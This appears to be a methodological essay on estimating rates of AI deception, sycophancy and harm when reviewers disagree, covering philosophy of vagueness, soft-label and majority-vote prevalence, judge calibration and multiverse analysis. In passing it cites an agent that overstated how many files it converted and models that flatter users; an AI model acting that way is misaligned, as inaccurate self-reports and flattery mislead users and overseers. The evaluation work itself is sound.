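Careful reviewers can disagree about a question that has an answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* distinguishes *relative* borderline cases, which the available method can't settle but another might, from *absolute* ones, which no possible inquiry could settle. In a relative case, detectives sometimes couldn't tell which of two identical twins had committed a murder until they learned that twins have different fingerprints. The smallest number of grains that makes a heap illustrates the absolute kind, because no discovery will reveal it.

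Some disputes about deception are of the detective's kind. Take the agent that overstated how many files it had converted, and suppose everyone agrees that this is deception only if it had registered the failures. Without a record of its reasoning, reviewers are guessing at a missing fact, so the rate is hidden. Better logs, or better tools for examining what a model represents as true, could uncover it. (What a model "registered" may itself turn out to be vague, in which case even perfect tools would leave some items open.)

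A word like "derogatory" can seem unclear when raters are only missing a fact about the case. In *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2024) ask whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American may take it as an affectionate name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers football team, while a Dutch reader may recognize a slur from the Second World War. The researchers treat both answers as correct, which makes sense if raters will only ever see the sentence. But learning who said it, and to whom, would probably settle whether it was derogatory.

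The other disputes would remain even if reviewers knew every fact about the conversation. Some arise because the category has a vague threshold, such as how much praise a mediocre business plan deserves. Others arise because reviewers use one word for competing concepts, as when some define deception by intent and others by effect.

In *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, the philosopher Kit Fine (1975) makes the difference exact with an invented word, "nice", that applies to numbers above 15 and doesn't apply to numbers below 13. Its definition leaves 13, 14 and 15 open, which makes the word vague in Fine's sense. Of the numbers from 1 to 20, five are nice, twelve are not, and three are undecided, and better arithmetic wouldn't decide them. Completing the definition with a cutoff would make the share of nice numbers 25%, 30%, 35% or 40%, depending on where the cutoff falls.

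Fine also imagines a version of "nice" with two complete definitions, "above 15" and "above 14", and calls it ambiguous. The share is 25% under the first definition and 30% under the second. Neither example has a true share to discover, only shares that follow from choosing a definition.

Before calling a deception rate indeterminate, an evaluator should check whether the reviewers disagree only because they lack facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that people who wrongly decide a question has no answer stop looking for one. For example, "Where does the tail of a snake begin?" sounds unanswerable, but the tail begins where the rib cage ends.

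### A boundary that nobody can find

Some philosophers hold that even when a threshold is vague, every case falls on one side of it or the other. Suppose a hundred replies to the same mediocre business plan run from one with no praise, which is not sycophantic, to one that clearly is, with each reply slightly more flattering than the one before. If a slight increase in praise could never turn an acceptable reply into a sycophantic one, the last reply would be acceptable too. They conclude that at least one of the slight increases must turn an acceptable reply into a sycophantic one.

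*Epistemicists* accept this result. *What makes it a heap?* (Williamson 1996) discusses the view that vague expressions have sharp boundaries whose location speakers can't recognize. According to *Can Vagueness Cut Out at Any Order*, Williamson's version holds that the language has only one correct sharp interpretation. If so, only one of the sharp lines that reviewers might draw for sycophancy is correct, and the data have a true rate. The premise that several definitions are admissible would then be false, because all but one would be wrong even though nobody could rule them out.

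Williamson argues that we can't find the line because knowledge needs a margin for error. Suppose the line falls between replies 40 and 41. Someone who correctly calls reply 40 acceptable, but would have said the same of 41, is right only by luck. The line's position also depends on how a great many people use the word, and Williamson compares its unpredictability to that of long-term weather.

Dorr (2003), in *Vagueness Without Ignorance*, argues that our hesitation about borderline cases isn't ignorance. We don't know whether there is intelligent life elsewhere in the galaxy because we lack information. But someone who knew all the relevant facts still wouldn't want to say yes or no if asked whether a glass that is two-thirds full is "pretty full". An epistemicist can reply that the exact point at which a glass becomes "pretty full" is one of the relevant facts. *The Epistemic Conception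 of Vagueness* argues that two people can give opposite verdicts on a borderline case without either being at fault, and that Williamson's account offers no plausible explanation of our ignorance throughout the borderline region.

If epistemicism is right, a true rate exists, but evaluators have no way to estimate it. Neither more conversations nor more readers would locate the line, so a developer can't defend a published 9% by saying that it approximates the unknowable figure. The view does affect how one might describe the spread, because it makes sense to assign probabilities to the line's possible positions only if there is a hidden line, though epistemicism gives no basis for choosing those probabilities.

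Epistemicism also helps only with vague thresholds. If "deception" has one meaning that requires intent and another that doesn't, an evaluator would still have to say which meaning the rate uses, even if both had sharp boundaries.

### What holds on every sharpening

Fine's paper defends a rival view, *supervaluationism*, which doesn't need a hidden line. A sentence with a vague term in it is true if it comes out true on every admissible way of making the term completely precise. It is false if it comes out false on all of them, and otherwise it is neither. (Fine later came to doubt the whole idea of an isolated borderline case, but supervaluationism remains a standard position.)

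The disputed reply supported quitting a job with eight months of savings and nothing else lined up. Depending on how "sycophantic" is made precise, the reply is supportive if savings count as a plan, or sycophantic if a plan requires another job. "This reply is sycophantic" is therefore neither true nor false, and the two readers who disagreed about it were arguing over something the word's meaning doesn't settle.

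Other statements about the same reply are settled. It is true that the reply either is or isn't sycophantic, because every sharpening puts it on one side or the other. Suppose a second person gets the identical reply and is in the same position except for having only two months of savings. If the reply to the first person is sycophantic, so is the reply to the second, because no sensible sharpening would count the plan as better with less savings. Fine calls such truths *penumbral*, meaning that they hold about borderline cases even when nothing settles the cases themselves.

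The same reasoning applies to rates. Suppose one chatbot has a sycophancy rate of 4% on the strictest admissible definition and 12% on the loosest, while another has rates of 2% and 9%. If the second chatbot's rate is also lower on every definition in between, it is settled that the second is less sycophantic, even though neither has a settled rate.

Under supervaluationism, "there is exactly one correct rate" is true because every sharpening of the category produces exactly one percentage. Yet it isn't true of any particular percentage that it is the correct rate. Critics find this odd, and complain that supervaluationists assert that a threshold exists and then add that they don't really mean it. The distinction matters when reporting rates because it is easy to go from "sycophancy must have some rate" to "our figure estimates it".

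The word "admissible" is vague too. Reviewers may disagree about whether a definition of sycophancy that counts every compliment is defensible. Fine accepts that there can be borderline cases of borderline cases, so supervaluationism doesn't provide a sharp line around the settled items.

### Settling the question with a rulebook

An evaluator can announce a definition, as the US Bureau of Labor Statistics does for unemployment, and apply it from then on. The number is then well defined, other people can reproduce it, and changes from month to month reflect changes in the AI system or its users, not in the definition.

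The announced number may still not answer the reader's question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses whether cutting off one of a two-headed man's heads decapitates him. Declaring that "decapitate" means "remove a head" would make the answer yes, but it would change the subject to something that only sounds like decapitation. Fine holds instead that a decision which fills a gap in a word's meaning extends the meaning without changing it. But even on Fine's view, other ways of filling the gap would have been just as good.

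Берlin and Swanda changed such decisions in their own rulebook. Version 1.0 of their harassment constitution excluded political criticism of public figures. On HarmBench it missed 26 conversations, 17 of which were requests to fabricate defamatory material about named politicians. All four annotators had called 23 of the 26 harassment. After a series of revisions, version 1.5 reduced the share of missed cases from 65% to 48%. There was a good reason to change the original ruling because it conflicted with what nearly everyone meant by harassment. Contested items have no such consensus to show that a ruling should change.

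A rulebook can also be perfectly clear and measure the wrong thing. Guerdan and colleagues' 2024 paper gives the example of labeling a comment as derogatory if it contains a word from a fixed list. Every comment then has one correct label, but the rate is misleading if the list is poorly chosen.

### Letting experts or the purpose decide

Experts can resolve some disputes because they know more. A lawyer can say whether an act is a crime in a given country, and a doctor can say whether a reassuring reply left out a dangerous symptom. But a doctor can't determine from medical knowledge alone how much reassurance is too much. Experts who share a profession may agree on that too, but the rate then reflects their profession's standards, and anyone who publishes the rate should say so.

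The purpose of a count is a better guide to what it should include. Berlin and Swanda label a user's intent separately from the content that appears in the conversation, because customers have different needs. If a chatbot refuses to write a defamatory message about a user's coworker, a company that only wants to keep harmful text off the screen has nothing to count, but a company whose security team investigates repeat abusers wants to count the attempt.

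Choosing a definition to suit a purpose is consistent with the premise that the data don't determine a definition, because people supply the purpose. Once an evaluator has stated a purpose, some definitions that were acceptable for the word alone will no longer be suitable, and the rest may give similar rates. Guerdan and colleagues' 2025 paper makes the related point that the share of readers who must call an item toxic before it counts as toxic is a policy decision.

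Readers use a published rate for different purposes. Someone deciding whether to check a coding agent's reports needs to know how often the reports would leave a false impression, whatever the cause. A researcher who worries that AI systems will plan to mislead their developers needs to know how often the false impression was intended, excluding honest mistakes. Both may look up the same "deception rate", but neither can tell whether it measures what they need unless it is published with a definition.

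## Averaging reviewers' judgments: soft-label prevalence

A developer who wants a single rate without choosing a definition can leave the choice to readers and average their answers. *Soft-label prevalence* is the average of the reader share $p(x)$ over all $N$ items:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} p(x).$$

Each conversation counts as a fraction of a case, so one that 30% of the panel would call sycophantic adds 0.3. In the invented sample of 10,000 conversations, the 700 with a reader share of 30% add 210 cases, the 200 with a share of 60% add 120, the 60 with a share of 90% add 54, and the 40 unanimous ones add 40. The total is 424 cases, or 4.24% of the sample.

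*Majority-vote prevalence* instead counts a conversation as a full case if more than half of the readers flag it, and as zero otherwise. If the whole panel voted, the 300 conversations in the bottom three rows of the sample would count, giving a prevalence of 3.0%. The 700 conversations that 30% of readers flag would add nothing.

### Why the number of readers matters

Evaluators can't have the whole panel read every conversation, so they hire a few readers. Suppose an evaluator draws readers at random from the panel for each conversation. Each reader votes yes with probability $p(x)$, so the expected fraction of yes votes is $p(x)$, however many readers there are. Averaging the observed fraction over a random sample of conversations gives an unbiased estimate of soft-label prevalence, meaning that it is neither too high nor too low on average.

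A majority vote doesn't have this property. With three readers, a conversation counts if all three say yes, which has probability $p^3$, or if exactly two do, which has probability $3p^2(1-p)$. The sum is

$$3p^2 - 2p^3.$$

For a reader share of 30% this comes to 21.6%, so about 151 of the 700 conversations that the panel as a whole would clear still count as cases. The same formula gives about 130 cases at 60%, 58 at 90% and 40 at 100%, for a total of 3.79%. Other numbers of readers give other rates:

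| Readers per conversation | Average of votes | Majority vote |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 4.24% | 4.24% |
| 3 | 4.24% | 3.79% |
| 5 | 4.24% | 3.50% |
| 11 | 4.24% | 3.05% |
| 21 | 4.24% | 2.84% |
| Whole panel | 4.24% | 3.00% |

As the number of readers grows, the majority rate falls below 3.0% before it comes back up. With 21 readers, the vote rarely flags conversations that 30% of readers would flag, but it still misses about one in six of those that 60% would flag, because 60% is closer to half. Two companies could test the same chatbot with readers from the same panel and publish 3.8% and 3.1% only because one hired three readers per conversation and the other hired eleven.

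A single reader's vote is also a poor guide to the panel's decision on a particular item. In an earlier version of their paper on judge models, Guerdan and colleagues simulated decisions to allow or block an output, and found that one rating per item gave a different decision from the full population on 30% of items. They generated items with widely varying mixes of opinion, so disagreement was much more common than in ordinary traffic. In the invented sample, one reader would disagree with the panel majority on only 3.0% of all conversations, but on 31% of the 960 disputed ones. On average, a single reader flags 210 conversations that the majority would clear and clears 86 that it would flag. The difference of 124 is the whole gap between the single-reader rate of 4.24% and the majority rate of 3.0%.

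One advantage of majority voting is that it removes most slips. Suppose every reader accidentally gives the wrong answer on 2% of conversations, in either direction. The average rises from 4.24% to 6.07%, mostly because of accidental yes votes on the 9,000 conversations that nobody objects to. The three-reader majority rises only from 3.79% to 3.95%, because two readers rarely slip on the same conversation. In simulations, Guerdan and colleagues found that even frequent slips had little effect on prevalence estimates unless they leaned toward one answer. But the property they simulated was common, so errors in the two directions could roughly cancel. When a behavior is rare, there are far more non-cases to mislabel than cases, so an evaluator who averages votes needs careful readers or a correction for their errors.

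### What the average measures

Soft-label prevalence is the probability that a randomly chosen reviewer would call a randomly chosen conversation a case of misbehavior. It is well defined, but it usually doesn't equal the misbehavior rate under any single definition.

If each reader applies one definition consistently, then the order of averaging can be reversed. Instead of averaging over readers for each conversation, one can work out each reader's rate over all conversations and then average the rates. Write $w_d$ for the fraction of the panel that holds definition $d$, and $r_d$ for the prevalence under that definition:

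$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_x p(x) = \sum_d w_d\, r_d.$$

Soft-label prevalence is the average of the definition-specific rates, weighted by how many readers hold each definition. Suppose a narrow definition of sycophancy gives a rate of 1%, a middle one 4% and a broad one 10%.

| Definition | Rate | Share of panel A | Share of panel B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Narrow | 1% | 50% | 20% |
| Middle | 4% | 30% | 30% |
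| Broad | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| **Soft-label prevalence** | | **3.7%** | **6.4%** |

Both panels read the same conversations from the same chatbot, and every reader is careful. The rate differs by 2.7 points because more people in panel B hold the broad definition. No reader in either panel would arrive at 3.7% or 6.4% after labeling every conversation, and both figures would badly mislead someone who cares about the narrow definition.

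The average weights each definition by its popularity, not its quality. That is appropriate for a company that wants to know how often its users would find a reply sycophantic, because an average over users measures this directly. But a researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot's flattery leads people into bad decisions needs a definition that tracks harm, and averaging opinions won't supply one.

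If each definition includes everything that the narrower ones do, the majority-vote rate is the rate under the middle reader's definition when readers are ordered from narrowest definition to broadest. It is insensitive to extreme readers, but a small change in the panel can change it sharply. If 49% of panel A used the narrow definition and 31% used the middle one, the whole panel's majority-vote rate would be 4%. Moving 2% of the panel from the middle definition to the narrow one would cut it to 1%, while soft-label prevalence would barely change, from 3.73% to 3.67%.

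### Choosing and describing the panel

Anyone who publishes a soft-label rate has therefore chosen a panel of reviewers instead of a definition of misbehavior, and that choice affects the rate just as much. Guerdan and colleagues' framework allows any population of raters. Their examples are the users of a system in one region, a demographic group such as women over 45, and licensed radiologists, each of which is a sensible panel for some purpose. When a chatbot gives personal advice, therapists may object to validation that ordinary users like, so switching the panel from users to therapists could raise the rate without any change in the chatbot.

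Evaluators who publish a rate should also report who the reviewers were, how they were recruited and what instructions they received. The instructions matter because training changes how reviewers judge. If reviewers study a long rulebook until they agree on everything, nearly every $p(x)$ becomes 0 or 1, and the average is the rate under the rulebook. That rate may be useful, but it no longer reflects a range of views.

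Quality checks can also change the panel. If a labeling company drops readers who often disagree with the majority, to get rid of careless ones, it could also remove everyone in panel A who uses the broad definition. The average over the remaining readers would then fall from 3.7% to 2.1%. Guerdan and colleagues reproduce a similar rule from one language task, whose instructions warn annotators that an automatic detector will estimate their accuracy and that they might be disqualified if it is too low. A check on items with indisputable answers is safer because it catches inattentive readers without penalizing those who hold an unpopular definition.

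If an evaluator publishes the rate for each group of readers, others can recompute the average with different weights, for example by giving therapists half the total weight. This only works for groups the evaluator sampled, and readers within a group may disagree as much as readers from different groups.

### More conversations or more readers

An evaluator usually samples both conversations and readers, and both add to the sampling error. The simplest design draws $n$ conversations at random and a fresh set of $m$ readers for each. The variance of the average is then

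$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\operatorname{Var}[p(x)] + \frac{\operatorname{E}[p(x)(1-p(x))]}{m}\right).$$

The first term comes from differences between conversations, and only more conversations will reduce it. The second comes from readers' disagreement about the same conversation, and either more conversations or more readers will reduce it. For a large population with the same reader shares as the invented sample, the two numerators are almost equal, at 0.0206 and 0.0200.

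With a budget of 3,000 labels, an evaluator could have one reader label each of 3,000 conversations, which gives a standard error of 0.37 percentage points. Three readers for each of 1,000 conversations would give 0.52 points. For estimating the average alone, a new conversation is always worth more than another opinion on an old one, as long as new conversations are free. If each costs something to obtain or to strip of personal details, the best number of readers is

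$$m = \sqrt{\frac{\text{cost of a conversation}}{\text{cost of a label}} \times \frac{\operatorname{E}[p(x)(1-p(x))]}{\operatorname{Var}[p(x)]}}.$$

In this sample, using three readers would make sense only if a conversation cost at least about nine times as much as a label.

In practice, the same small team often labels everything. If $R$ readers each label all $n$ conversations, the variance has three parts:

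$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{conversations}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{readers}}}{R} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}{nR}.$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{readers}}$ is the variance of readers' own rates, and labeling more conversations doesn't reduce it. In panel A, where readers' rates are 1%, 4% and 10%, the standard deviation between readers is 3.4 points. Even after labeling a million conversations, a team of ten will typically differ from the panel's average by about 1.1 points, because it may happen to include an extra reader who uses the broad definition. An error bar based only on the number of conversations would be close to zero. A hundred readers who each label a tenth as many conversations would cut the readers' part of the error to 0.34 points for the same number of labels.

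Hiring more readers makes the estimate of the panel's average more precise but does not affect definitional uncertainty. If all of panel A labeled every conversation, soft-label prevalence would be exactly 3.7%, and the three definitions would still give 1%, 4% and 10%.

### Forcing a yes or a no

The calculations so far leave out reviewers who would accept either yes or no. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025, final version) examines what happens when such reviewers have to choose one answer. It compares *forced choice*, in which raters pick the one option that applies best, with *response sets*, in which raters select every option that could reasonably apply.

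They prove that every possible combination of acceptable answers must have its own option for an evaluator to work out from forced votes which answers readers would accept, even if nobody makes mistakes. A yes-or-no question has two options but three combinations: only yes, only no, and either. Many different panels could therefore produce the same vote, and an evaluator couldn't tell them apart even knowing how often readers who accept either answer vote yes. Adding "maybe" as a third option, and telling readers to use it whenever both answers are reasonable, solves the problem.

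The loss also makes it hard to tell which judge model thinks most like people do. An example in the paper's appendix has a group of people and two judge models rate the same item:

| | Only yes | Only no | Either | Forced votes for yes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| People | 40% | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Judge Z | 0% | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Judge W | 40% | 50% | 10% | 50% |

Judge W accepts exactly the same answers as the people, but it breaks ties toward yes while they break them toward no. An evaluator who compares forced votes will therefore prefer judge Z, even though Z accepts quite different answers.

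Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, factual consistency and relevance. Judge models that did best by the usual forced-choice comparison performed up to 31% worse than those chosen using response sets.

The human data contained only forced choices, so the researchers had to assume what fraction of the people who chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. They call this fraction $\beta$ and use a single value for all items in a task. In the earlier version, the judge models' own answers to a toxicity task implied values from 0.04 to 0.44, which shows that $\beta$ varies a lot between models but doesn't establish its value for people. For the toxicity task in the later experiments, the researchers also picked comments that raters had disagreed on, so the results show what can happen on disputed items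 but don't measure how often it happens in ordinary traffic.

The assumed value of $\beta$ has a large effect on prevalence. The earlier version counted a comment as toxic if at least half of the raters would accept that label, and raising $\beta$ from 0 to 0.05 doubled the estimated rate. A small change can do this when many items are just below the cutoff. An average has no cutoff but can still be sensitive to $\beta$. In the invented sample, applying a $\beta$ of 0.05 to every "no" would raise soft-label prevalence from 4.24% to 9.0%, because 5% of readers would be assumed to accept "sycophantic" even for the 9,000 conversations that nobody flags. Applying it only to the 960 disputed conversations would give 4.5%. Clear items probably have a much lower $\beta$ than disputed ones, so an evaluator should measure $\beta$ by asking some readers both questions.

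Guerdan and colleagues describe forced choice as underestimating the prevalence of toxicity. This follows almost automatically from comparing it with the share of readers who accept "toxic" as a reasonable label, since that share presumably includes everyone who votes "toxic" and also some who vote "not toxic". By the same reasoning, forced choice underestimates how many comments could reasonably be called "not toxic". Whether to count everyone who accepts the label depends on the purpose. A company that wants to catch every questionable reply might prefer to, while one that publicly accuses a rival's chatbot of sycophancy should probably count only the readers who rule out "not sycophantic". A published share of readers should come with the exact question they answered.

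### Judge models and divided readers

Developers with millions of conversations will want a judge model to estimate $p(x)$ for each one, so they can average its estimates. The judge has to be *calibrated*, which here means that when it gives a probability of 30%, about 30% of readers say yes. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) show in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* that the usual way of calibrating a model makes it too sure of how readers will vote.

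The usual way to calibrate a model is to replace the votes on each item with the majority label and then adjust the model's *temperature*, a number that divides its raw scores. A higher temperature gives less extreme probabilities. If 70% of annotators choose the same label for every item in a group, the majority label is the same throughout, and the model is calibrated as if the annotators were unanimous. In a small artificial data set with such a group, calibrating this way cut the error against majority labels from 3.25% to 1.11% but raised the error against labels drawn from the full range of annotators from 6.26% to 9.64%. Tao and colleagues also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that this method sets the temperature too low and that the error tends to grow with disagreement. For one model and a set of ambiguous images, the temperature was 2.03 with majority labels and 3.18 with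 the full votes.

Those studies tested images and pairs of sentences, and nobody has shown how large the effect is for deception or sycophancy. But we can predict which way it would push a rate. In the invented sample, a judge that perfectly learned the panel's majority labels would report 3.0%, while the average reader share is 4.24%. Most of the difference would come from the 700 conversations with a 30% share, which the judge would treat as certainly fine.

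On all the paper's benchmarks, calibrating to one randomly chosen annotation per item worked as well as calibrating to the full set of votes. This fits the earlier result that one random reader per conversation gives an unbiased average. However, Guerdan and colleagues found in simulations that one to three ratings per item led to poor choices between judge models. The findings are compatible because calibration pools all the items to fit a few numbers, whereas their test depended on which side of a cutoff each item fell.

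Evaluators also need a way to score judges against divided readers. Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025), in *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, propose *soft accuracy*, the average overlap between the predicted and actual votes:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\sum_k \min(P_{ik}, Q_{ik}).$$

$P_{ik}$ is the share of people who give item $i$ label $k$, and $Q_{ik}$ is the judge's prediction of that share. If 30% of readers say yes and the judge predicts 0%, the overlap is 0.7. An older measure, based on Jensen-Shannon divergence (a standard distance between probability distributions), would give 0.83. The paper proves that the older measure never gives a lower score than the overlap, and warns that the older measure can give nearly perfect scores to wrong predictions.

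For rare behaviors, soft accuracy is itself too generous. *Soft macro F1*, another of their measures, calculates the overlap separately for each label, relative to how often people and the judge use it, and then averages the results. That gives a rare label as much weight as a common one. Three artificial judges show the difference on the invented sample:

| Judge's output | Estimated prevalence | Soft accuracy | Soft macro F1 |
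|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% for every conversation | 0% | 95.8% | 49% |
| The panel's majority label | 3.0% | 97.0% | 79% |
| 4.24% for every conversation | 4.24% | 92.4% | 53% |

The judge with the right prevalence has the lowest soft accuracy, and the one that never flags anything scores nearly 96%. So a high score on either measure isn't evidence that a judge will get the rate right. Comparing a judge's average output with the average human vote on a random sample checks this directly, but it isn't enough, because the third judge would pass and then report 4.24% for every future chatbot, however sycophantic. A useful judge needs to pass this check on conversations from several systems and give higher scores to the conversations that more readers flag.

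### A few clear cases or many doubtful ones

The most serious objection to soft-label prevalence is that very different chatbots can have the same rate. Suppose one chatbot flatters users outrageously in 4% of conversations and behaves well in the rest, and every reader flags the flattery. Another is a little too warm in 40% of conversations, and one reader in ten objects to each of those. Both have a soft-label prevalence of 4%. The first has a definite fault that its developer should track down, but it is debatable whether the second needs to change at all, since most readers accept its style every time. Their majority-vote rates, 4% and 0%, distinguish the two but make the second chatbot look perfect.

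The natural reply is to publish the distribution of $p(x)$ along with its average, as in the five rows of the invented sample. Readers could then see that 40 of the 424 "cases" come from conversations that every reviewer flagged and 210 from conversations that most of the panel would clear.

This requires more than one reader per conversation, so it conflicts with the cheapest way to estimate the average. It also requires some care, because the votes of a few readers look more decisive than the panel really is. If three readers labeled each conversation in the sample, the expected counts would be:

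| Yes votes out of three | Conversations |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 9,253 |
| 1 | 368 |
| 2 | 233 |
| 3 | 146 |

All three readers flag 146 conversations, but the whole panel would be unanimous about only 40 of them. The other 106 are disputed conversations on which three readers happened to agree. An evaluator who published this table as the distribution of $p(x)$ would report more than three times as many unanimous cases as there are. Using more readers per conversation reduces this error, and it is fine to use many readers on a random subset and only one on the rest.

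Two readers per conversation are enough to estimate a simpler summary, the share of conversations on which a pair of readers disagrees. Its expected value is twice the average of $p(x)(1-p(x))$. This is 0% for the chatbot with the outrageous flattery, 7.2% for the slightly warm one, and 4.0% for the invented sample. With little extra work, an evaluator could publish "4.24%, with pairs of readers disagreeing on 4.0% of conversations", which would show that the 424 cases are not all clear ones.

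Even the full distribution of $p(x)$ doesn't show whether the same readers object each time. Suppose the definitions in the invented sample are nested, so that anyone who flags a mildly disputed conversation also flags all the worse ones. Then 10% of readers flag 0.4% of conversations, 30% flag 1%, another 30% flag 3%, and the last 30% flag 10% (the extremes are what every reader flags and what any reader flags). But the same values of $p(x)$ could also arise if readers were about equally strict, each flagging about 4.24% of conversations, and differed only over which ones. Publishing each reader's own rate, from a random batch of conversations large enough to measure it, would show which case applies.

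## Recomputing the rate under rival definitions

Panel A's soft-label rate of 3.7% came from mixing three definitions that gave rates of 1%, 4% and 10%. An evaluator can instead label the same items under each admissible definition and publish every rate. A reader who cares about one definition can then look up its rate.

To see how this works, give the three definitions some content. Suppose that in 10,000 conversations where a user has made a mistake:

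- 100 replies endorse the mistake.
- 300 replies hedge, neither endorsing the mistake nor correcting it.
- 600 replies correct the mistake, but only after comforting the user at length.

The narrow definition of sycophancy counts only the endorsements (1%). The middle one also counts hedging (4%), and the broad one counts the lengthy comfort as well (10%).

The evaluator first writes down the choices that reviewers dispute, here whether hedging counts and whether lengthy comfort counts. Two yes-or-no choices give four possible definitions. The fourth, which counts comfort but not hedging, would give a rate of 7%, but it's hard to defend because it counts a late correction as misbehavior but not a missing one. The evaluator drops it and records the reason. The evaluator should do all this before anyone has seen a rate, since it is easy to find fault with a definition once you know that it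 makes your product look bad.

Readers can go through the conversations once, answering simpler questions about each reply, such as whether it endorses the mistake and whether it ever corrects it. A computer can then apply each of the three definitions to their answers. Any differences between the three rates then come only from the definitions. If readers relabeled everything for each definition, some of the difference would come from their slips and changes of mood.

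The evaluator then reports all three rates and how much each choice adds. Counting hedging as sycophancy adds three percentage points and counting comfort adds six, so whether comfort counts is the most useful question to settle. These effects can be added together only because no reply falls into two of the groups. If many replies both hedged and comforted, the effect of counting one would depend on whether the other was counted, and the evaluator would need to report the rate for every combination.

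### Multiverse and specification-curve analysis

The method comes from psychology. Steegen et al. (2016) point out in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* that researchers partly construct the data they analyze. They decide whom to exclude, how to group answers and where to put cutoffs, and often several options are reasonable. A *multiverse analysis* runs the same analysis on every data set that a reasonable combination of these options would produce.

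Steegen et al. used two studies of whether women's religious and political attitudes vary with fertility over the menstrual cycle, and whether the pattern differs between single women and those in relationships. One questionnaire answer was "dating or involved with only one partner", and the original researchers had counted women who chose it as single. Steegen et al. also tried counting them as being in a relationship, and leaving them out. These options, combined with other choices such as which days count as fertile, produced 120 data sets for the first study and 210 for the second.

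The first study had reported a statistically significant result for religiosity, but only 7 of the 120 data sets produced one. In the second study, the result for social attitudes was significant in 49% of the data sets, depending largely on how the ambiguous answer was classified. It was almost always significant when women who gave that answer counted as single, and never when they counted as being in a relationship. Steegen et al. point out that a more precise question would have removed this choice, leaving 70 data sets instead of 210. An AI evaluator who finds that one choice causes most of the spread can likewise look for a clearer question.

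*Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) introduced a closely related method called specification-curve analysis. The researcher identifies all the analyses that are justified, valid and not redundant, then plots their results, usually from lowest to highest with the choices that produced each result marked below it. A small table is enough for three definitions of sycophancy, but for thirty the chart makes it much easier to see which choice goes with the high rates.

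Researchers often guard against convenient choices by *preregistering* a study, which means publishing their analysis plan before collecting data. Steegen et al. note that this doesn't replace a multiverse analysis, because a researcher who commits to one analysis in advance still reports only one of the results the data could have given. In *Multicurious*, a guide to the method, Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026) recommend combining the two by preregistering the whole list of analyses, with the reasons for including or excluding each combination of choices.

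### Six definitions of dementia

Dementia research shows how much a definition can change a rate. In *The Effect of Different Diagnostic Criteria on the Prevalence of Dementia*, Erkinjuntti et al. (1997) applied six widely used diagnostic systems to the same 1,879 people, all aged 65 or older, from a Canadian study of aging. Under ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification, 3.1% of them (about 58 people) had dementia. Under DSM-III, an American psychiatric manual, 29.1% did (about 547 people). Because both rates come from the same people, sampling error can't explain the gap.

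Only 20 people had dementia under all six systems. Nearly three times as many had it under ICD-10, the strictest system, so about two thirds of those people did not qualify under at least one of the others. Unlike the narrow, middle and broad definitions of sycophancy, these definitions don't nest inside each other. Two definitions that don't nest can give the same rate while applying to different items, and a table of rates alone would make them look interchangeable. The number of items flagged under every definition and the number flagged under at least one are therefore worth reporting too.

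Erkinjuntti et al. also looked for the criteria behind the disagreement. DSM-III and ICD-10 diagnoses differed most often because of how the two treated long-term memory, executive function (roughly, planning and self-control), social activities and the duration of symptoms. Knowing this lets a doctor say what the dispute is about, which can't be learned from the tenfold difference in percentages alone.

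Part of that tenfold difference may be avoidable. The six systems included three successive editions of the American manual, and the oldest of them gave the highest rate. Anyone who excludes replaced editions would get a narrower range. We also can't infer from the dementia rates how far apart definitions of deception or sycophancy are. But professional bodies wrote these dementia definitions with care, so careful drafting doesn't necessarily bring rates close together.

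### Wording noise and contested content

When a judge model does the labeling, the rate can change even if the definition stays the same. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected one response from each of six models to each of the 400 harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark. One judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, labeled every response under 12 prompts. All 12 defined harm the same way, as specific, actionable information that enables the harmful behavior in the request. The prompts varied in whether they told the judge to assess a response claim by claim or as a whole, and in whether they gave it the role of an experienced safety expert. Each of the four combinations came in three wordings.

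| Model tested | Lowest harmful rate | Highest harmful rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% |

The largest swing was 24.2 percentage points, for DeepSeek V3. Most of it came from wording rather than the prompt's structure or the expert role, since rewording alone moved the rate by up to 20.1 points. For example, DeepSeek V3's rate was 21.1% with a prompt that began "Evaluate AI model responses for harmful content using claim-level decomposition" and 35.1% with one that began "Decompose and evaluate AI responses for harmful content at the claim level".

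The difference between those two sentences is labeling noise and doesn't belong in a definition range, since nobody would defend them as rival definitions of harm. An evaluator can easily include such noise by writing only one prompt for each definition. If the resulting rates are 14 points apart, the evaluator can't tell whether the definitions or the wordings caused the gap.

Wording each definition in several ways helps to separate the effect of the definition from the effect of its wording. Suppose three wordings of one definition give rates of 3%, 4% and 5%, and three wordings of another give 8%, 9% and 13%. The averages differ by six points (4% against 10%), and even the closest rates from the two definitions are three points apart, so the definitions matter. If the second definition had given 2%, 4% and 9%, the averages would differ by only one point, which could easily be noise. Averaging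 doesn't remove an error that all the wordings share, so someone also has to check labels by hand.

Nearly all of the apparent sensitivity to wording in Zhang's results came from copyright requests. Their harmful rate moved by 39.6 points across the 12 prompts, while the rate for misinformation, the next most sensitive category, moved by only 5.4 points. Copyright makes up a quarter of the requests, so its swing moves the overall rate by about ten points. Averaged over the six models, the overall rate ranged from 5.7% to 17.6%, or about 12 points.

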